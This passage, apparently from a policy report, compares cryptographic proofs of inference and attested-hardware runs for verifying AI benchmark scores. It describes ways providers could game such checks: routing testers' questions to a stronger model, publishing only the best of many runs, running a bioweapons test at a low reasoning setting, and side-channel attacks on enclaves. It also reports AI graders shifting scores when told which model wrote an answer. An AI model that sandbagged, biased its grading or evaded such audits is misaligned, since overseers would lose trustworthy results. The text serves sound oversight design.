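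The speeds were measured on different chips, so they are more useful for judging each system's order of magnitude than for ranking the systems. The 131 seconds is also less reliable than the other figures, because Liang and colleagues added up timings of separate operations on synthetic inputs instead of timing a complete proof of a real model.

Cryptographic proofs have become much faster to generate. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model that FlashProve handles in seconds. But FlashProve needs roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, which rules it out for everyday chats.

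Proving a test takes much less work than proving a training run. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could prove the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours, and a 24-thread processor could check the proofs in under five hours. Neither would be a serious burden for a company that spent months training the model. The main obstacle is the limit of 1,024 tokens, because the tests that matter most for safety now involve agents that work for hours.

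### The copy that the proof describes

Sable and FlashProve prove statements about a copy of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Commercial services use floating-point numbers, and the small rounding differences sometimes change the next token. Solberg reports that the most likely next token differs between FlashProve's copy and the original in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. In Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model at every position.

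An honest provider could therefore fail to prove its own real replies. The mismatch is less serious for a benchmark, because the provider can run the whole test on the copy. Solberg found that the copies of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a general knowledge test and within 1.7 points on school mathematics. These tests don't measure whether a copy refuses dangerous requests as often as the original.

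Song tries to avoid the copy by checking random samples of the real floating-point computation. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Reducing that allowance to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315. The design has appeared only in a single-author preprint, so it needs outside scrutiny before a regulator relies on it.

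Two other systems also save time by sampling. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports results for a model with 70 billion parameters, but from only one run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts checking time from an older system's 2.36 seconds to about 12 milliseconds, but the proof has to include some of the model's weights.

Faults in these systems can leak secrets or allow false proofs to be accepted. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable for open models. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and Infobae reports that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. Researchers verified FlashProve's protocol with the proof assistant Lean, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol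 and the running code all match. A bug in the code could allow a false statement to be accepted even if the mathematics is sound.

### Tests inside attested hardware

The alternative to mathematical proof is to trust the processor. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where the machine's owner can't read the memory or change the program. The processor then signs an attestation, a statement of exactly which software it loaded.

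*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses a sealed hardware area to run a safety test when the provider and evaluator don't trust each other. The provider uploads its encrypted weights to this area, and the evaluator uploads its encrypted questions and test program. The sealed area decrypts both, runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, together with hashes of the weights, program and questions. This keeps the weights hidden from the evaluator and the questions hidden from the provider.

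Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits to fit into memory. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a normal graphics chip without the seal, and scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. They report that it cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip, but their prices ($5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) imply nearly 50 times. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of the same kind of processor without a sealed area.

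Most of that overhead comes from running the model on an ordinary processor. It is expected to fall to about five times with graphics chips that support sealed areas, but in 2025 these areas couldn't span several chips, as the largest models require. Companies already use the technique to protect customers' data. Examples in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* include Google's Private AI Compute and a scheme Anthropic developed with Pattern Labs, both from 2025.

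Everyone involved has to trust the chip's maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have broken sealed areas by inferring secrets from side effects such as timing, by interfering with the processor while it runs, and by tricking it about which part of memory it is reading. Because the attestation lists the software version, a verifier can reject versions with known flaws. Running the test on several makers' chips makes a false score less likely but raises the risk of a leak, since an attacker needs to break only one of them.

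Song adds that attestation doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

### A claimed benchmark score

A provider reports that its new closed model scored 71% on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a testing organisation keeps private. It can support this claim with a hash of the model's weights, with an attested run in a secure enclave, or by letting the testing organisation rerun the questions through the provider's ordinary online service.

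| Question | Hash | Attested run | Outside rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which exact file does the claim concern? | yes, once someone can hash the file | yes | no, the tester sees only a web address |
| Did the model score 71%? | no | yes, with those settings | yes, to within about 3 points |
| Were the questions in the training data? | no | no | no, unless the tester writes new ones |
| Do customers get the same model? | no | only if the service also runs in attested hardware | probably, on the day of the test |
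| Could the model score higher with a better set-up? | no | no | partly, if the tester tries several |

The attested run and the rerun make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well. The rerun can detect an exaggerated score, but the provider could secretly route the tester's questions to a stronger model to inflate the results. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* describes this risk. A proof like FlashProve's, attached to each answer, would expose the switch. However, labs would first have to publish a fingerprint of every model, and no lab, including Anthropic, plans to deploy the system.

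The results of tests with written answers also depend on who grades them. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found in a pilot study that AI graders changed their scores on some tasks when told which model had written the answer. It proposes that graders commit to their scores before the models' names are revealed. An attestation could show that the grading program ran as agreed, but not that it graded fairly.

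Zero-knowledge proofs and attested runs would help downstream providers and the public more than the AI Office, which can demand the weights, hash the file and run the test itself.

### Runs and questions outside the record

A proof covers only the computation it records. If a provider runs a 100-question test 20 times in a secure enclave and publishes only the best result, the attestation will be genuine, but the score will probably be too high. A model with an independent 71% chance of answering each question correctly would average about 79% on the best of 20 runs. A public log of results helps only if the provider can't leave out any runs, so the evaluator should agree on the number of runs with the provider beforehand and start them itself.

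A provider that wants its model to look harmless could run a bioweapons test at a low reasoning setting to get a low score, and the attestation would still be genuine. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much such settings can affect results. A proof also can't show that the test measured the right ability.

The auditor can close part of this gap by choosing both the questions and the settings after the provider has committed to its weights. Signatories could do this now with no cryptography beyond a hash. The provider would send the AI Office the hash of the finished model. The external evaluator would then pick the tests and settings and quote the same hash in its report. Comparing hashes would reveal any change to the model between the test and the release, provided that someone outside the company can hash the file that customers actually use.
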